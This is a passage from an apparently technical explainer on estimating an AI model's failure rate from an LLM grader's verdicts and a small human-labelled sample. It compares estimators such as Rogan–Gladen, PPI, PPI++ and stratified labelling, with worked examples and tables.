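Suppose reviewers label 500 random outputs of the new model and find 17 failures, 10 of which the grader flagged. The grader also flagged 18 acceptable outputs, so it flagged 28 in total, or 5.6% of the sample. It flagged 4.48% of a very large number of other outputs. The sample therefore contains, by chance, a higher share of flagged outputs than usual, and probably a higher share of failures too.

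| Use of the 500 labels | λ | Estimate (true rate 2.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the failures | 0 | 3.4% |
| PPI++ | 0.34 | 3.0% |
| PPI | 1 | 2.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen with re-estimated Se and Sp | 1.81 | 1.4% |

Rogan–Gladen is in this table because it is the same formula with λ = 1/J when Se and Sp come from the same labelled sample. It therefore multiplies the chance excess of flags by 1.81, which is far too much here.

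*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* adds an estimator based on the *efficient influence function*, a tool from statistical theory for finding the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts it is easy to calculate. Ten of the 28 flagged outputs in the sample were failures, and 7 of the 472 passed ones. Weighting these shares by how often the grader flags and passes outputs in general gives

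0.0448 × 10/28 + 0.9552 × 7/472 = 3.0%

The paper proves that this formula is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples when verdicts are binary. It is the same conditional calibration formula that gave the wrong answer with shares from the old model. Here the shares come from a random sample of the new model's outputs, so they are the right ones.

### How little the grader adds when failures are rare

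How much PPI++ saves depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited grading, its variance is 1 − ρ² times that of a plain count, where

ρ² = J²·π(1 − π) / [p(1 − p)]

On the old model, ρ² was 0.60, so the grader would have reduced the number of labels needed by 60%. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same after the update, ρ² would still have fallen to 0.36, because a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. With sensitivity down to 0.557, J is 0.53 and ρ² is 0.18, so PPI++ cuts the variance of the estimate from a random sample by about 18%.

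*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the same factor of 1 − ρ² for the number of labels a study needs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses it to plan how many human reviews to buy. When ρ² is 0.7, matching the precision of 200 human labels takes 65 human labels and 2,000 grader verdicts. More verdicts could not reduce the number of human labels below 60. At a ρ² of 0.18, that minimum would be about 165.

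The next table shows how many labels from the new model each method needs for a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, if grading is unlimited. The last row is a sampling plan explained below.

| Method | Sensitivity still 0.84 | Sensitivity 0.557 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen with re-estimated Se and Sp | 1,950 | 5,070 |
| PPI | 1,320 | 1,650 |
| Count the failures | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| PPI++ | 700 | 900 |
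| Label flagged and passed outputs at the best separate rates | 330 | 670 |

Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI can both be less precise than ignoring the grader and counting failures in the labelled sample. The variance of Rogan–Gladen is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of the count, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels, so it helps only when ρ² is above one half.

Few real graders reach that level. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* reports a test in which eight models graded one another's answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions, giving 56 pairs of grader and model. Calibrating the grader saved human labels, compared with counting errors directly, in only 6 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images. The test also favoured calibration by assuming that the developer could choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label without reading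 others to find them.

Accuracy was a poor guide to which graders would help. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as counting failures directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

When labels are few, PPI++ can do worse than using the labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that its intervals are always better, but this is a large-sample result. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise in the estimated λ can outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed labels, PPI++ beats a plain average only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.10 with 100 labels. The correlation in the example is 0.42, well above this threshold.

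However, failure labels do not follow a bell curve, and rare failures make λ hard to estimate. With 50 labels from the new model, there is a 24% chance that none is a failure. In that case, the estimates of λ and the failure rate are both zero, no matter how many outputs the grader has flagged. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual PPI++ intervals tend to be too narrow, because the same labels determine both λ and the estimate. To fix this, they split the labels in half, use each half to choose λ for the other, and average the two results.

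### Labelling flagged and passed outputs separately

A developer can save more by letting the grader's verdicts decide which outputs people read. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged outputs and a separate random sample of the passed ones. If a and b are the shares of failures they find in each, the estimate is

π̂ = p·a + (1 − p)·b

This is unbiased for any split of the labels, because the formula restores each group to its true size. The best split, known as *Neyman allocation*, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. In the example, 34.9% of flagged outputs and 1.3% of passed outputs are failures:

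- flagged: 0.0448 × √(0.349 × 0.651) = 0.0213
- passed: 0.9552 × √(0.013 × 0.987) = 0.1081

Flagged outputs should therefore get 0.0213/0.1294, or about 16% of the labels, although they are only 4.5% of all outputs. This split cuts the variance by about 38% compared with a random sample of the same size, roughly twice the reduction from PPI++. The developer has to estimate a and b beforehand, for instance from a pilot sample. A bad split loses much of the benefit. Dividing the labels equally, for example, would cut the variance by only 11%.

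The best split gives 84% of the labels to outputs that the grader passed, but those outputs still cause 84% of the remaining variance. The grader passes 955 of every 1,000 outputs, including about 12 of the 28 failures. With 100 labels, reviewers would read 84 passed outputs and find about one failure on average. Each such failure would raise the estimate by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for a failure among the 16 flagged outputs. A third of the time, reviewers would find no missed failures, and the estimate would include only failures that the grader had caught.

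*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes the same difficulty in an audit of a language model that labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote postings but wrongly flagged under 1% of the others, so reading only the flagged postings would have made it look very reliable. Most of the uncertainty in the audit came from the largest group of unflagged postings, where one posting that was read could represent 300.

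### Results on real comparisons

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, the influence-function estimator and PPI++ have the lowest variance, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. In its simulations, Se and Sp were between 0.6 and 0.8, and between 1% and 10% of 2,000 outputs had human labels. When Se and Sp were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the two best methods.

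On the three sets of Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, with 41 to 49 votes for calibration, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of interval for Claude's win rate |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and influence function | 27–30 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but intervals that wide almost always would. Win rates near 50% are also the easiest case for a grader. The lowest rate in the simulations was 10%, so neither test covers rare failures.

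Fiedler compared model-specific methods on the MMLU-Pro answers of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. For an equal budget, PPI++ used half as many labels from each model, so that the total matched the number of Qwen labels in the shared correction. For a double budget, both PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen used the full number from each. These are the estimates of Gemma 3's failure rate with Mistral Large as the grader:

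| Subject | True rate | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels | Rogan–Gladen, own labels, double budget | PPI++, equal budget | PPI++, double budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26% | 33% | 28% (17–41%) | 26% (20–32%) | 26% (22–30%) |
| Biology | 23% | 76% | 43% (0–100%) | 19% (11–28%) | 19% (15–25%) |
| Law | 67% | 65% | 98% (62–100%) | 63% (55–71%) | 63% (58–68%) |

The PPI++ interval contained the true rate every time, and the method used no more labels than the shared correction. This was mostly due to the human labels. In mathematics, counting failures among the 430 labelled answers alone would have given an interval of about 4.2 points either side, compared with 4.0 for PPI++.

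In biology, PPI++ still overestimated the difference between the two models. Gemma 3 was better by 4.8 points, but the estimates ranged from 13 to 15 points, and three of the four intervals excluded the true gap. Doubling the labels narrowed the intervals without moving their centres. Fiedler attributes the error to the weak graders, but chance is a likely cause. Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3 is only 0.09, so PPI++ gives its verdicts almost no weight and estimates Gemma 3's failure rate almost entirely from the labelled answers. Those labels all came from one random third of the questions, on which Gemma 3 may have done unusually well. A small labelled sample removes the need for stable error rates, but it can still be unrepresentative by chance.

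### Rogan–Gladen or PPI++?

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because, unlike PPI, it remains valid under label shift. Fiedler prefers PPI++ with labels from each model, because it doesn't require the grader's error rates to stay the same between models. Both are right for the cases they consider, and the choice depends mainly on where the labels come from.

PPI++ offers no escape if the only labels come from another model. Even with stable error rates, it is then unbiased only if λ = 1/J, as explained earlier, and Fiedler proves that this turns it into Rogan–Gladen. With the old model's labelled sample, the formula is

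π̂_new = π̂_old + (p_new − p_old)/J

The labelled sample obeys the mixing equation exactly, since Se, Sp and the old failure rate all come from the same counts, so

π̂_old = (p_old + Sp − 1)/J

Substituting this into the first line, the old flagged rate cancels:

π̂_new = (p_old + Sp − 1)/J + (p_new − p_old)/J = (p_new + Sp − 1)/J

The correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Without labels from the new model, a developer who wants a single figure for its failure rate has to assume that the grader's error rates are the same on the new model as on the earlier one.

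When the labelled outputs are a random sample from the new model, their failure rate differs from that of the unlabelled outputs only by chance, so resistance to label shift is no longer an advantage. PPI++ is then a better choice than Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues' argument applies again if the model stays the same but users later start sending harder prompts. The failure rate then rises above that of the labelled sample, which biases PPI++. Rogan–Gladen remains valid if the grader's error rates are the same on the new prompts as on the old ones.

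### Using a few labels where they matter most

The developer may have reason to think the error rates have changed on only one kind of output. In the earlier example of long cautionary refusals, correcting short and long outputs separately with the old labels would give the failure rate a standard error of about 4.4 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the long outputs, because so few of the old labels were for long outputs.

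Suppose reviewers label 100 long outputs from the new model. If we use these labels to estimate the failure rate on long outputs, and still correct the short outputs with the grader's error rates from the earlier model, the standard error falls to about 1.0 point. It is 1.65 points when the 100 labels are spread over all outputs. The result still depends on the grader's error rates on short outputs being the same for both models.

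Shen and colleagues use the grader's confidence to form the groups. They estimate the failure rate and both error rates within each group, keeping the error rates inside limits calculated from the new labels. On conversations that people had labelled safe or unsafe, this reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% compared with leading alternatives when labels were scarce. The version without groups reduced it by about 9%.

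Labelling the same number of answers from every group can give a less accurate estimate than a simple random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* reports simulated audits of GPT-5.5's exam answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, slightly better than the 2.8 expected from a simple random sample. Allocating the labels equally raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in a few large groups that then got too few labels.

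### Can a small sample show that the old error rates still hold?

A developer might use the new labels for Fiedler's check, which estimates the difference in J between the two models, instead of estimating the failure rate directly. Reuse can be unsafe even when the interval for that difference includes zero, as happened in mathematics and engineering.

One reason is that the check has little power when failures are rare. A sample of 500 outputs from the updated model would contain about 14 failures. The estimated difference in J would have a standard error of 0.14, mostly because sensitivity would be estimated from only those 14 failures. The true difference in the example is large, at −0.28, yet the 95% interval would exclude zero only slightly more than half the time.

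A one-point rise in specificity changes J by 0.01, far too little to detect when J has a standard error of 0.14. Checking specificity separately is more informative, and the acceptable outputs needed to do so are plentiful.

An interval that includes zero shows only that the data are compatible with no change. To justify reusing the old error rates, the developer would have to set a limit on the error in the corrected rate, then show that the error stays below it across the whole interval for the changes in Se and Sp. With 500 new labels and the 300 old non-failures, the change in specificity alone has a standard error of about 1.25 points, so its interval would allow errors in the corrected rate of about 3 points in either direction. Counting the failures among the same 500 labels would give the new model's failure rate to within about 1.4 points.
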